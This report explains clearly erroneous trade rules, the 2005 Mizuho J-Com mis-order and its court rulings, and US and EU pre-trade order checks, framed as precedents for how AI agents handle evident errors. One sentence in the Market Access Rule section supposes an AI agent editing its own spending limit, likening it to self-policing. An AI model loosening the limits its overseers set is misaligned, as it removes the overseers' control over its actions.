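# Clearly erroneous trade rules and fat-finger controls as precedents for handling errors by AI agents

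## What counts as an evident trading error and when it can be caught

Stock exchanges and brokers handle mistaken orders with fixed numerical thresholds. Traders call a slip such as an extra zero a fat-finger error, and a fat-finger control compares an order's price, size or value with a limit before the order reaches the market. A clearly erroneous trade rule allows an exchange or a regulator to cancel a completed trade if its price is too far from a reference price, usually the price of the last sale before it. While the market is open, exchanges also set moving limits on prices and pause trading. All of these measures are meant to catch evident errors, which are mistakes that can be recognized from the order itself, or by comparing it with ordinary values, without asking what whoever placed the order was thinking.

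An AI agent is an AI system that follows instructions to take actions, such as paying, trading, sending or deleting, on behalf of a person or firm (its principal). When may an agent decline or undo a literal instruction because it is clear from a number that the instruction must be wrong? American brokers have had written rules on a narrow version of that question since April 1990, judging by the amendment history of *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body.

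### The life of an order

When a client uses her broker's app to order 1,000 shares of a company trading at about $3, the order goes to the broker, not directly to the stock exchange as she may well believe. *Executing an Order*, published for investors by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, explains that the broker then decides where to send it. The broker can choose an exchange, a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at publicly quoted prices), or an electronic network that matches orders automatically, or it can fill the order from its own stock of shares. This usually takes very little time, but the price can move before the order is filled.

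Suppose the broker picks an exchange. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of unmatched buy and sell orders sorted by price. Its computer matches the client's order with the cheapest sell order, then the next cheapest, until she has her 1,000 shares. This matching is called execution, and each match is a trade.

How much she pays depends on the type of order. A market order is an order to buy or sell at the best available price. In an example from the SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, an investor orders 1,000 shares at a quoted $3.00, gets 500 of them at that price and pays more for the rest, because no more shares were on offer at $3.00. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, so a buy order with a limit of $10 executes at $10 or lower, or not at all.

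A market order with two extra zeros in its quantity will keep filling at worse and worse prices because it has no price limit. A limit order stops at its limit, but the limit may itself be the mistake. If someone enters a sell limit of $40 for a share worth $900, the exchange still sells the first shares to the highest bidders, near $900. The price falls towards $40 only if the order is large enough to use up the bids in between, so a wrong price does most of its damage when the quantity is also large.

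A stop order becomes a market order once the share reaches a set price. Investors use sell stops to limit their losses, but these orders can also spread the effects of one bad trade. A mistaken sale at a low price can trigger other investors' stops, and their sales push the price lower still.

At settlement, the buyer officially receives the shares and the seller receives the cash. For most US securities, this has happened one business day after the trade since 28 May 2024, as the SEC's *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle* sets out. Between execution and settlement, each side holds only a claim on the other, so cancelling a trade means cancelling two claims. After settlement, the buyer would have to return the shares and the seller the money. Some rules use the settlement date as a cutoff. FINRA's special power to void a series of trades that all relied on the same badly wrong information about a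 security ends for each trade once it reaches its settlement date.

### The forms an error takes

FINRA's *11891. General* defines a trade as clearly erroneous when there is "an obvious error in any term", such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. The table gives an invented example of each common form of error.

| Form of error | Invented example | What looks unusual |
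|---|---|---|
| Swapped fields | A trader means to sell 40 shares at $900 and enters 900 shares at $40. | The price, and perhaps the quantity |
| Extra zeros | A clerk means to buy 1,000 shares and enters 100,000. | The quantity |
| Wrong unit or currency | A broker means to bid 450 pence a share and enters 450 pounds. | The price |
| Buy for sell | A client asks to sell 300 shares and the broker buys 300. | Nothing in the order itself |
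| Duplicated orders from software | A program gets no confirmation of a 500-share order and sends it 200 more times. | The number of orders, each of them normal |

No single numerical check catches all five errors. Swapping the price and quantity fields, as Mizuho Securities did in Tokyo in December 2005, doesn't change the order's total value. For example, 40 times $900 and 900 times $40 both come to $36,000, so a check on the order's stated value would miss the mistake, but a check on its price would catch it. Duplicated orders pass every check that looks at one order at a time. Someone can detect a buy order entered instead of a sell order only by comparing it with the client's instruction or holdings.

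*Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a consultation report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national regulators, describes two cases that show how large trading errors can be. On 14 May 2001 a dealer in London entered orders for a basket of shares worth nearly £300 million when he apparently meant about £3 million. Several thousand trades resulted, and the FTSE 100 index fell by almost 2.5% during that day's closing auction. On 5 December 2003 a software loop repeatedly sent a single customer's orders for shares of Corinthian Colleges, listed on Nasdaq, to several markets. Nasdaq halted trading in the share for 57 minutes and cancelled every trade reported to it from the twelve minutes before the halt.

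Exchanges have differed on what counts as an error. Many that answered IOSCO's survey included trading-system malfunctions as well as human mistakes, while others included only human mistakes. Some also applied their error policies to chains of stop orders, where it is hard to identify anyone who made a mistake. In July 2003, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange voided about 600 trades in a stock-index future after stop orders triggered one another.

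### Errors and regrets

Market rules give no relief for a deliberate trade that turns out badly, such as buying 1,000 shares that then fall in price. *ERCC* (2024), the International Capital Market Association's (ICMA's) recommendations for the European market in short-term loans against bonds, distinguishes "incorrect execution", such as entering too many zeros, from "a poor trading decision". Paradigm's *Trade Error FAQ*, written for the institutions that trade on its platform, also excludes "buyer's / seller's remorse", but it is much stricter because it excludes carelessness in entering data as well.

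This line exists mostly because of incentives. If a trader could cancel a trade by saying he had made a mistake, he could buy shares, wait ten minutes, keep them if they rose and claim an error if they fell. The seller would carry all the risk and get nothing in return. IOSCO and ICMA warn that traders may use cancellation to manipulate or game the market. FINRA accordingly cautions that a firm's "simple assertion" of a mistake may not be enough.

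The rules therefore require evidence beyond the trader's intention. Instinet's *Clearly Erroneous Transaction Policy* requires both that someone entered the order in error, for instance in its price, quantity or symbol, and that it executed at a price substantially away from the market. The percentage guidelines in FINRA's rule on listed shares use only price. They measure how far the trade's price is from the reference price, not what the trader intended, although an officer may weigh other circumstances in many cases.

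This makes the test quick and hard to game, but the test also misses some real errors and can count deliberate trades as evident errors. Someone who buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 in a busy stock may move the price by only a fraction of a percent. That is a real mistake, and FINRA's definition mentions the number of shares, but the trade doesn't qualify as an error under the percentage thresholds. A deliberate trade at a price far from the market can qualify.

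When an intruder breaks into a brokerage account and trades from it, FINRA does not treat the trades as clearly erroneous, however odd they look. It leaves it to firms to protect their accounts from this kind of fraud.

### Three points of intervention

Stopping an error does the least harm before execution, either in the broker's system or when the order reaches the exchange. A hard block rejects the order, while a soft warning alerts the person entering it, who can dismiss the alert. Nearly all the exchanges in IOSCO's survey already had some measure of this kind two decades ago, such as filters on price and quantity or alerts for unusual orders. A check at this stage can still prevent all the harm from an error, because there is no trade yet for anyone else to rely on. It can hurt only a client whose unusual order was correct, since the price may be gone by the time someone confirms the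 order.

Once the first trades have executed, a price band (a moving range around recent prices, outside which trades may not execute) or a pause can keep the rest of a mistaken order from trading at absurd prices. It can also interrupt a chain of stop orders, but it cannot undo completed trades. Intervening at this stage can also harm people who had no part in the error. During the 57-minute Corinthian halt, holders who wanted to sell on Nasdaq for unrelated reasons could not.

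After execution, a trade can still be cancelled, which voids it, or adjusted, which corrects its price and lets it stand. Both remedies can spare whoever made the error most of the loss, but that money comes from the counterparty.

Cancelling an erroneous trade can hurt a buyer who made no mistake. Suppose a share trades at $50, a seller mistakenly offers some at $30, and a buyer takes them and resells them a minute later at $48. The exchange cancels the sale at $30 but lets the sale at $48 stand because it was close enough to the usual price. The buyer now owes shares he does not have and must buy them at $50, losing $2 on each. A rule based on price alone treats all buyers in his position the same. Some saw the bargain and rushed to take it, and it is hard to feel very sorry for them. Others had placed an order to buy at $30 the week before and were asleep when it was filled.

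The harm also reaches other traders, who act on the false price in that share and in related ones. IOSCO found it unclear how far they could get compensation or undo their own trades. Uncertainty about which trades will stand can also make people trade more nervously. There is therefore a respectable case for never cancelling trades, because traders then know that their trades will stand, and they take more care when they bear the losses from their own mistakes. IOSCO accepted this as a legitimate policy for an exchange. ICMA comes close to it, recommending that the party in error normally make the opposite trade at once and bear the difference, and that trades be cancelled only in exceptional cases.

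For a trade to be cancelled, someone has to be able to order it. TSX's *Erroneous Trade & Trade Amendment Policy*, from the Toronto exchange, normally requires both parties to agree, although they may ask the Canadian regulator for help. The weakness of relying on agreement is that one party can refuse. FINRA says the American rule arose partly because one party refused to cancel a trade on a Nasdaq system that was "clearly an error", 10 points away from the best quoted price. Instinet avoids this problem by making advance consent to cancellations a condition of using its system.

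The three stages can also substitute for one another. FINRA (2022), a filing with the SEC, proposed limiting the circumstances in which FINRA would review trades. Under the rule now in force, a trade in a listed share between 9:30 and 4:00 can be cancelled as clearly erroneous only in a few situations, chiefly where price bands did not cover the share, were unavailable or failed to hold because of a technical fault. American regulators have in effect shifted much of the error handling from the last stage to the middle one, where it harms fewer innocent people.

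### Who makes the rules in the United States

Each exchange writes rules for trading on its own market, and FINRA writes rules for brokers, including rules for off-exchange trades in listed shares. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires both to file proposed rule changes with the SEC, which can attach conditions to its approval. For example, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026), the SEC has conditionally approved trading 23 hours a day on five exchanges, subject among other things to the readiness of the systems that publish quotes and trades. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) gives 6 December 2026 as the expected start at Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, with generally only limit orders eligible overnight. That restriction excludes market orders, which set no worst acceptable price, during the hours when the order book is likely to be thinnest.

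The same share can trade under several rulebooks, which could easily lead to different rulings on the same error. In 2009 the exchanges and FINRA therefore aligned their definitions and percentages, with SEC approval. When an exchange cancels trades, FINRA also generally cancels trades it oversees that were made at about the same price and time. If several exchanges have related trades and one of them lets its trades stand, FINRA will not cancel the trades it oversees if its staff decide that doing so would be inconsistent with market integrity and investor protection.

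In most cases FINRA's officers act on their own initiative, generally within half an hour of learning of a trade. A firm harmed by a cancellation can usually appeal, but a FINRA member that refuses to carry out a final ruling, as the counterparty in the Nasdaq dispute did, now breaches the rules.

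## The J-Com order of 8 December 2005, minute by minute

On 8 December 2005 Mizuho Securities, a large Tokyo broker, meant to sell one share for a client but offered 610,000. Within ten minutes the mistake had cost it about ¥40 billion (roughly $340 million at the time). Mizuho later sued the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and the courts had to decide at what minute the exchange should have stopped trading, so the case left an unusually exact record. *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), a set of seminar slides on the appeal judgment from the Japanese software foundation SOFTIC, gives the sequence of events to the second.

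### The order and the warning

J-Com, a staffing agency for telecoms companies, was making its debut that morning on Mothers, the exchange's market for start-ups. It had 14,500 shares, of which only 3,000 were sold in the public offering, at ¥610,000 each. When the market opened at 9:00, buyers far outnumbered sellers. In that situation the exchange delays trading and displays a special quote, a price meant to attract sellers, which it raises step by step. By 9:20 the quote had reached ¥672,000 and no shares had traded.

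At 9:27:56 a Mizuho employee entered a client's order to sell one share at ¥610,000, but swapped the quantity and the price. The order offered 610,000 shares at ¥1, about 42 times as many as J-Com had outstanding. The terminal displayed the warning "Beyond price limit". The employee overrode it by pressing Enter twice, and the order went to the exchange.

The courts treated that as reckless, but Mizuho had a decent answer. *みずほ証券株式会社 vs株式会社東京証券取引所*, a digest of the case by the lawyer 松島 (2013), reports it. According to Mizuho, the terminal compared each price with a pre-opening quote of ¥971,000 and warned about any sale at ¥871,000 or less. The correct order, at ¥610,000, would have set off the same warning, and the employee would have had to dismiss it to place the order. If that is right, the warning was no evidence of a mistake, and it could only have helped someone who took it as a reason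 to reread the whole order.

A hard block on quantity would have caught the error, but Mizuho had no limit tied to the number of shares a company has issued. It also did not require a second person to look at an order after a warning. It had never told the employee what to do about warnings, and the employee had received the terminal's manual but had not read it.

Brokers had made similar errors before. In 2001 UBS Warburg meant to sell 16 shares of Dentsu, a newly listed advertising company, at ¥610,000 each, but offered 610,000 shares at ¥16. Nihon Keizai Shimbun's *TSE Mulls Emergency Steps To Prevent Turmoil After Mizuho Sec Blunder* (2005) and the newspaper's follow-up reports describe that case and a Deutsche Securities order from the same year in which 90,000 Isuzu shares became 90 million. In both cases, staff had overlooked warnings on the screen. In December 2001 the exchange told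 brokers that employees were dealing with such warnings on their own judgment, and that a supervisor ought to check the order too. The advice was not binding, and Mizuho had still not followed it four years later. Regulators elsewhere later made checks on orders compulsory.

The exchange's computer had no cap on quantity either. An exchange official told Nihon Keizai Shimbun that setting a maximum order size for every share would have slowed the system down.

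### Whether J-Com had a price limit that day

The newspaper explained that the exchange had accepted a ¥1 order because a new share has no price limit until it has an opening price. The order then led to an opening price, which set the limit. The newspaper also reported that J-Com had fallen to this "limit-down level" of ¥572,000 within three minutes.

*ジェイコム株誤発注事件* (東城, 2010), a lawyer's seminar paper on the first judgment, explains that a share in J-Com's price range could normally move ¥100,000 up or down from a base price. J-Com had never traded, so it had no base price. Mizuho's order filled the shortage of sell orders, and the first trades took place at the special quote of ¥672,000. That became the opening price, and the limits were then ¥572,000 and ¥772,000.

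Most of the order was still unsold at that point, and its price of ¥1 was now far below the lower limit. The exchange's rules treat such an order as an order at the nearest limit. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To all investors and concerned parties*, its notice explaining the incident, calls this "deemed processing". The rest of the order therefore became an offer to sell at ¥572,000, and the computer matched it with one buyer after another as the price fell from ¥672,000.

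Nobody bought a J-Com share for ¥1. Later that morning the price reversed and rose to ¥772,000, pushed up by investors on internet message boards who guessed that a broker had made a mistake and would have to buy the shares back.

The accident could happen only because the share was newly listed. In *みずほ証券は何故、誤注文を訂正できなかったのか？*, a research note from four days later, 吉川 (2005) points out that on an ordinary day trading starts from the last closing price, so a ¥1 order would not have traded. According to Mizuho, the words "Beyond price limit" on the employee's screen referred to the terminal's own range around ¥971,000. The exchange had no limit for J-Com at that moment.

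### Nine minutes of selling

| Time | Shares sold so far | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:27:56 | 0 | The exchange accepts the order. |
| 9:29:21 | 1,822 | Mizuho tries to cancel and fails. |
| 9:31:29 | 14,696 | Sales exceed the number of J-Com shares in existence. |
| 9:33:25 | 43,535 | Sales exceed three times that number. |
| 9:35:00 | 89,898 | On the High Court's later finding, a halt was possible by now. |
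| 9:37:17 | 610,000 | The order disappears; Mizuho itself has bought 467,688 of the shares. |

The selling sped up. About 100 shares a second were sold between 9:29:21 and 9:31:29, about 250 a second over the next two minutes, and nearly 490 a second in the final 95 seconds before 9:35. More than half of the shares sold before 9:35 were sold in those 95 seconds.

The exchange noticed the order almost at once. Three employees it had assigned to watch J-Com saw unexpected trades around 9:28. They refreshed a screen that lists orders above 5,000 units (for J-Com a unit was one share), found an order to sell 610,000 shares, and immediately suspected a mistake. Under their manual, they were supposed to contact the broker and, if the order was wrong, ask for its cancellation.

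At 9:29:46 one of them called the number Mizuho had registered for its trading manager. Someone else answered, and the caller gave the wrong stock code. He called again at 9:30:39 with the right code and reached a different employee, who promised to pass the message on. At 9:32:39 he called to ask whether everything was all right, since the order was still there. The person who answered thought somebody was dealing with it.

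These three could not halt trading themselves. A halt required a proposal from a separate administrative group and an executive's approval. By about 9:30, four members of that group had gathered around a screen, knowing the order's price and quantity. Their leader was in a meeting, and when he heard the news he assumed that Mizuho would cancel. One of the four said they might have to consider a halt. The others asked whether it was right to take away everybody else's chance to trade.

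A colleague fetched the leader out of his meeting at 9:32 or 9:33, and within about a minute the leader had come to favor a halt. At about 9:34 he walked to the monitoring team's room, saw people gathered at the terminal, and walked back without saying anything. At 9:35:25 his group called Mizuho again.

The staff queried the order by telephone, which is a sensible procedure when a strange order is waiting in the order book or the broker can withdraw it at will. But this order was executing the whole time, and Mizuho had already tried to withdraw it. Mizuho had known since 9:29 that something was wrong with the cancellation and did not tell the exchange until 9:36.

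### Why the cancellation failed

Mizuho spotted its error about as quickly as the exchange did. Around 9:28, a colleague of the employee noticed an enormous J-Com order on a screen and said so aloud, and the employee admitted the error. The colleague checked the details and entered a cancellation at 9:29:21.

The fault that defeated it went back to a test of the exchange's trading system in February 2000. Fujitsu, which built the system, was repairing a different problem with cancellations during the first trades in a new share. It added a shortcut that let the software stop looking for an order that had already sold completely. Under certain conditions the shortcut misfired:

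1. Mizuho's order turned an excess of buyers into an excess of sellers. The software recorded which order had done this, because such an order might be only partly sold after the first trades.
2. The first trades took place at ¥672,000. When they were complete, one part of the program erased the record.
3. The unsold remainder stayed in the order book as a sale at ¥572,000 and went on finding buyers.
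4. The cancellation arrived. Another part of the program looked for the record, to see whether this was the order that might have a remainder. It found nothing.
5. The software therefore classed the order as completely sold and ended the search, and the remainder stayed where it was.

At 9:29:26 the system sent Mizuho a contradictory reply stating that the whole order had executed and that the number of shares executed was 1,822.

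A working cancellation would have stopped the sale at 1,822 shares. At the average loss per share that the courts later used, about ¥286,000, Mizuho would have lost around ¥0.5 billion. The exchange at first blamed Mizuho, saying its cancellation had not named the new price of ¥572,000. Three days later it withdrew that explanation and apologised for it.

### Buying the shares back

At 9:30:49 the colleague rang Mizuho's own IT department, which promised to call back. At about 9:35:40 another employee thought of getting round the problem by buying everything Mizuho was selling. He tried this on the firm's usual terminal, but its order limit blocked the purchase. An order for 500 shares went through, but he would never have caught up at that rate.

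Mizuho thus had a limit that let the erroneous order through but blocked the repair. A cap on the money value of an order would explain this. The swapped fields gave the erroneous order a stated value of only ¥610,000, while a corrective order for half a million shares at ¥572,000 comes to ¥286 billion. Any safeguard that treats corrective orders like all others risks blocking the repair of an error it missed.

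The employee switched to an exchange-supplied terminal, which had no such limit. Meanwhile, at 9:36, the head of Mizuho's equity department was on the phone with the exchange. In the call, which 東城 quotes, Mizuho said it should in theory be able to cancel the order but for some reason could not. The man at the exchange replied that cancelling was basically the only way, and that J-Com's shares had already turned over about three times.

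At 9:37:08 Mizuho entered a buy order large enough to absorb the rest of its sell order, and nine seconds later the sell order was gone. At about 9:37:25 the group leader at the exchange took over the telephone to say he was halting trading. When he learned that the order was already gone, he hung up.

### Settlement and the buyers' profits

Mizuho had bought 467,688 of the shares from itself, and these trades cancelled out. That left 142,311 shares sold to other people, not counting the one that belonged to the client. Mizuho bought some of them back in the market that day but remained short just over 96,000 shares, more than six times the number of J-Com shares that existed.

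The trades stood nevertheless. Japan had no rule allowing the exchange to cancel them, though it adopted one later. Japan's civil code lets a party escape a contract made by mistake, but not if the party was grossly negligent. The legal scholar 千手 (2013), in *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任*, thinks someone who typed "610,000 shares at ¥1" probably was.

The clearing house, the company that stands between buyers and sellers at settlement, used an emergency provision that let it change the terms of settlement when there were not enough share certificates. It had not used this power since it was founded in 2002. Buyers received cash instead of shares, in what Nihon Keizai Shimbun called the first cash settlement in 55 years. Mizuho paid out ¥88.6 billion this way, or a little over ¥900,000 a share, for shares it had mostly sold at ¥572,000. After all purchases, sales and cash payments, its trading loss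 came to ¥40.74 billion.

Much of that money went to other brokers. UBS gained the most, about ¥12 billion. It said that its Tokyo branch had passed on many buy orders from overseas units and had stopped when it realised it had bought more shares than J-Com had issued. The branch manager added, with some justification, that the exchange should never have accepted those orders and should have suspended trading.

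The government minister for financial services said that profiting from the error was "not a beautiful story". On 20 December UBS and five other firms told a panel of the ruling party that they intended to give up their gains. The brokers' association proposed that firms pay their gains into a fund for protecting investors, so none of the money would have gone back to Mizuho. The scheme was voluntary. Some of the smaller firms among the 20 to 25 that had profited objected to it, saying that they had broken no law and that markets were for seizing opportunities.

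### What the courts decided

The financial regulator ordered both Mizuho and the exchange to improve their controls, and the exchange's president resigned. Mizuho then sued the exchange for about ¥41.5 billion, although their contract exempted the exchange from liability for losses in the use of its facilities unless it had acted with intent or gross negligence. The Tokyo District Court awarded Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion in December 2009, and both sides appealed. The Tokyo High Court ruled on 24 July 2013.

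The High Court found that the exchange had failed in its duty to supply a computer system that could process cancellations, and that hiring a reputable firm to build the system did not excuse the failure. But it did not find gross negligence, which would have required that the exchange or Fujitsu could easily have foreseen and avoided the fault.

The experts disagreed about how easy the fault was to find. Mizuho's experts argued that the obvious way to test the repair was to cancel an order after the first trades in a new share, since nearly all real cancellations arrive then. The exchange's experts replied that the original problem had occurred during those first trades, so a tester would naturally have repeated the test at the same point. The record would still have been there, so the cancellation would have worked and the test would have missed the fault. The judges could not choose between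 the two views. They were wary of hindsight, because Mizuho's experts had written their opinions after the cause was known, and they noted that the fault required several conditions at once and had stayed hidden for over five years.

In *システム開発・運用と重過失*, a comment on the judgment, the law professor 弥永 (2013) approves of the caution but worries that a defendant might escape liability simply by finding an expert who will call the fault hard to avoid. 弥永 adds that if swapped fields are a common mistake, as Mizuho said they were, it is less clear that the failure to test properly was excusable.

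Mizuho won on the halt. The exchange's rules allowed it to suspend trading when something abnormal was happening, and the High Court held that the law gave it this power to protect the public and investors, so that in some circumstances it had a duty to use it. The judges then went through the morning looking for the moment when the duty arose:

- At about 9:28 the staff had found the order but could reasonably expect a cancellation to deal with it.
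- At 9:29:26 the system sent its contradictory message, but the staff did not read every message it sent, and nobody had told them of a fault.
- Shortly after 9:33:30 the administrative group could see without difficulty that sales had passed three times the company's share count. A halt took about a minute to carry out, so trading could have stopped by 9:35:00 at the latest.

From 9:35 the failure to act was grossly negligent. Nobody could settle an order for 42 times the shares in existence, the price was absurd next to an offering price of ¥610,000, and the harm was easy to foresee. All of this was apparent from about 9:30, when the group learned the order's price and quantity. The legal position changed afterwards because the normal remedy was visibly failing while trades that could not settle piled up.

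The first judgment had used the same cut-off, and 東城, in a seminar paper on that judgment, calls this hard on the staff. They had under four minutes, a halt would have hurt traders who had nothing to do with the error, and by 9:35:25 they were on the telephone to find out whether a halt was necessary. He also found no clear reason for treating three times the share count as decisive. Some participants in the seminar suspected that the court had picked the time to divide the loss fairly.

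That division went as follows. The High Court spread the ¥40.74 billion evenly over the 142,311 shares sold to outsiders. Outsiders had bought 52,413 of them after 9:35, so the exchange's part was

¥40,739,997,000 ÷ 142,311 × 52,413 ≈ ¥15.0 billion.

Trading and clearing fees brought the figure to ¥15,017,326,441. The court then took off 30% for Mizuho's own fault, citing the swapped fields, the dismissed warning, the unread manual, the missing limit on quantity and the lack of a second check. (The SOFTIC slides print this step as a multiplication by 0.3, but their result is 70% of that figure, and 松島 confirms the 30% reduction.) That left ¥10,512,128,508. 東京証券取引所グループ's *訴訟の判決について* (2009) shows that the District Court had reached the same amount and added ¥200 million for lawyers' fees, which makes the ¥10.7 billion. Before interest, Mizuho recovered roughly a quarter of its loss.

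Some commentators think the 30% reduction was too large, and others think it was too small. 弥永 compares Mizuho to a patient who carelessly injures himself and then receives bad hospital treatment, and argues that no court would reduce the hospital's liability because the patient caused the original injury. 千手, writing about the first judgment, compares Mizuho to a householder who starts a fire and then complains that the firemen were slow, and thinks Mizuho was mostly to blame.

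The hospital comparison seems better for the minutes after 9:35. Mizuho already bore the whole loss on shares sold before then, including those sold while its cancellation was stuck in a faulty system. But Mizuho's missing controls made a halt necessary, and a court asked to divide the loss fairly could hardly ignore them.

The Supreme Court dismissed both sides' appeals on 3 September 2015, which made the High Court's judgment final. Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc. (“TSE”)* (2015) puts the total with interest at about ¥12.8 billion. The exchange had paid ¥13.2 billion in 2009 to avoid enforcement of the first judgment. It had already recovered the difference, according to *子会社に対する訴訟の判決確定に関するお知らせ* (2015), a notice from its parent company, 日本取引所グループ.

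### The four fail-safe measures

Mizuho had also argued that an exchange should not depend on its cancellation function always working. The High Court agreed up to a point. Good faith required the exchange to back up its computer with other safeguards, and the court named four possible ones:

1. Refuse orders whose price lies outside a set range.
2. Give up deemed processing, so that an order outside the limits is not converted into one at the limit.
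3. Hold back execution for a time when an order cannot be cancelled, or when there seems to be something wrong with letting it trade.
4. If trades go through because a cancellation failed, put the parties afterwards in the position they would have been in had it worked.

Any of these measures would probably have changed the outcome. The first would have kept out the ¥1 order, and in the lower court Mizuho had wanted the same rule to exclude orders for more shares than a company has issued. The second would have removed one of the conditions for the software fault, which affected only orders that had gone through deemed processing. The third would have given the people on the telephone the time they needed. The fourth would have undone the sales made after 9:29:21, at the expense of the buyers.

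But the court did not find the exchange at fault for lacking such rules. Choosing them is part of designing a market, which takes specialist and technical judgment, and the duty to provide them was secondary to the duty to supply a working system. The exchange would have been in breach only if it had gone far beyond its discretion, and the judges saw no sign that it had.

東城 criticized the lower court for reaching the same conclusion. He thought the lack of any rule for undoing unintended trades after a system failure was a better ground for blaming the exchange than its staff's few minutes of hesitation. Someone at his seminar objected that faults can combine in endless ways and no rulebook can cover them all. That is a fair objection to rules aimed at particular faults, but the fourth measure would apply whatever had stopped the cancellation.

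The exchange used something like the third measure after J-Com. SOFTIC mentions a case in which the exchange held off matching an abnormal order while the broker cancelled it.

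## Price and size checks before an order reaches the market

The Mizuho employee who entered the J-Com order got past the warning by pressing Enter twice. A warning like that would not be enough for an American broker today. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which requires a broker's systems to reject orders that break preset limits before they reach an exchange. European law requires similar checks from firms that trade by algorithm. Neither set of rules gives numbers for the limits, so each firm has to choose its own and be ready to defend them.

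### What American brokers must do

By 2010 some brokers were letting clients such as hedge funds send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's identification code, bypassing the broker's own systems. Traders called this "naked" access when no filter checked the orders first. The broker was legally responsible for the resulting trades but might not know about them. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the SEC's market access rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

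The rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange or to one of the private trading systems that compete with exchanges. The broker must have controls that reject two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a client, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on credit or capital
- orders that look like mistakes, because their price or size is outside set limits (one at a time or over a short period) or because they seem to be duplicates

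The broker must also block orders that would break other trading rules, such as orders for a stock that an exchange has halted. It must allow only authorized people to use its trading systems, and it must send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers orders typed by a person as well as those generated by a computer. The checks must be automatic unless the order never passes through an electronic system, as when a broker on an exchange floor takes it by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand.

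The staff also considered "chase and cancel" systems, which let a bad order through and immediately send a cancellation after it. They decided that these systems do not comply, partly because the order might execute first. The J-Com case shows that the cancellation may also fail.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It can buy software from an outside firm or use tools supplied by an exchange, but only its own staff may adjust the limits, and it must investigate for itself whether the tools work. The SEC did not want clients to run the checks because a client would in effect be "policing itself". An AI agent that could edit its own spending limit would be doing the same. A broker may never hand over the financial checks, but it may hand over some of the regulatory checks to a client that is also a registered broker and knows the final customer better.

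Some firms argued that exchanges should check orders, since an exchange can treat all its incoming orders alike. The SEC kept the main duty on brokers and left exchanges free to add their own checks. Keeping the duty on brokers seems right for limits on a client's total exposure, because an exchange does not see the orders the client sends elsewhere.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work and document the review, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. When the SEC (2025) invited comments in July 2025 on renewing clearance for the rule's paperwork, it described the core requirement in the same terms as in 2010. In September, the SEC (2025) estimated that about 500 brokers were subject to the rule and that each spent 160 hours a year on it. That time comes to about $72,000 per broker at the hourly cost the SEC assumed, and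 hardware and software add about $20,500 by the same estimate.

### How the European rules differ

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers firms that trade by algorithm and firms that give clients direct electronic access to a market. Its article 15 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages a firm sends to place, change or cancel them. The FIX standard, a common format for electronic trading messages, has separate codes for price, value and quantity checks, which the FIX Trading Community links to article 15. Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry* dates its version of the article January 2018 and lists no known changes.

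The American rule refers to duplicate orders, while the European one requires a throttle that counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A throttle can stop a software loop even if each order differs slightly from the last and so might pass a check for duplicates.

Before using a new algorithm, a European firm must also set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of markets it uses. With these limits in place, a fault in the algorithm should show up before it can do much damage. The firm must also have a kill switch that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

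The practical difference between Article 15 and the American staff's position on chase and cancel may be small. Article 15 sounds looser because it refers to price limits that "block or cancel" orders, but the regulation's preamble says that these controls should run before the firm submits an order.

European firms must also assess their systems every year. Senior management approves the resulting report, and the internal audit department, if there is one, audits it. As part of the assessment, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. The American rule doesn't set a test volume, but it requires the chief executive to certify compliance.

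A companion regulation requires the markets themselves to run price, value and volume checks on incoming orders (*Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the copy published by the FCA, the British regulator). An order that gets past a European broker's checks should therefore be checked again at the exchange.

### The checks as formulas

In the table, P is the price on the order, R is the reference price, Q is the number of shares in the order, and A is the average number of shares traded per day. E is the value of the client's earlier orders that still count towards its total limit. The limits are invented.

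| Check | The order passes if |
|---|---|
| Price, for a purchase | (P − R) ÷ R is at most 5% |
| Price, for a sale | (R − P) ÷ R is at most 5% |
| Value | Q × P is at most $2 million |
| Size | Q ÷ A is at most 2% |
| Message rate | the client has sent at most 100 messages in the last second |
| Total exposure | E + Q × P is at most $10 million |

This version of the price check applies in only one direction. An offer to buy a $40 share for $20 will probably sit in the order book, so it does little harm, but an offer to buy at $80 can push the price up. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000, which a price check catches.

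A market order has no price to check, so only the other checks can stop it. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA (2025) recommends stopping market orders that are too large relative to average daily volume, particularly in shares that trade rarely.

A value check multiplies an order's size by a price, so its result depends on which price the firm uses. Mizuho's order, with its price and share count swapped, was worth very little at its stated price of ¥1. At J-Com's offering price it was worth about ¥372 billion, which almost any limit would have stopped. A value check can therefore catch this kind of swap if it uses the reference price.

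A size check can compare an order with the share's average daily volume. If 10 million shares normally trade in a day, an order for 5,000 is 0.05% of that volume. If only 20,000 trade, the same order is 25% and could move the price a long way. A newly listed share such as J-Com has no average volume yet, so a firm needs another measure, such as the number of shares the company has issued.

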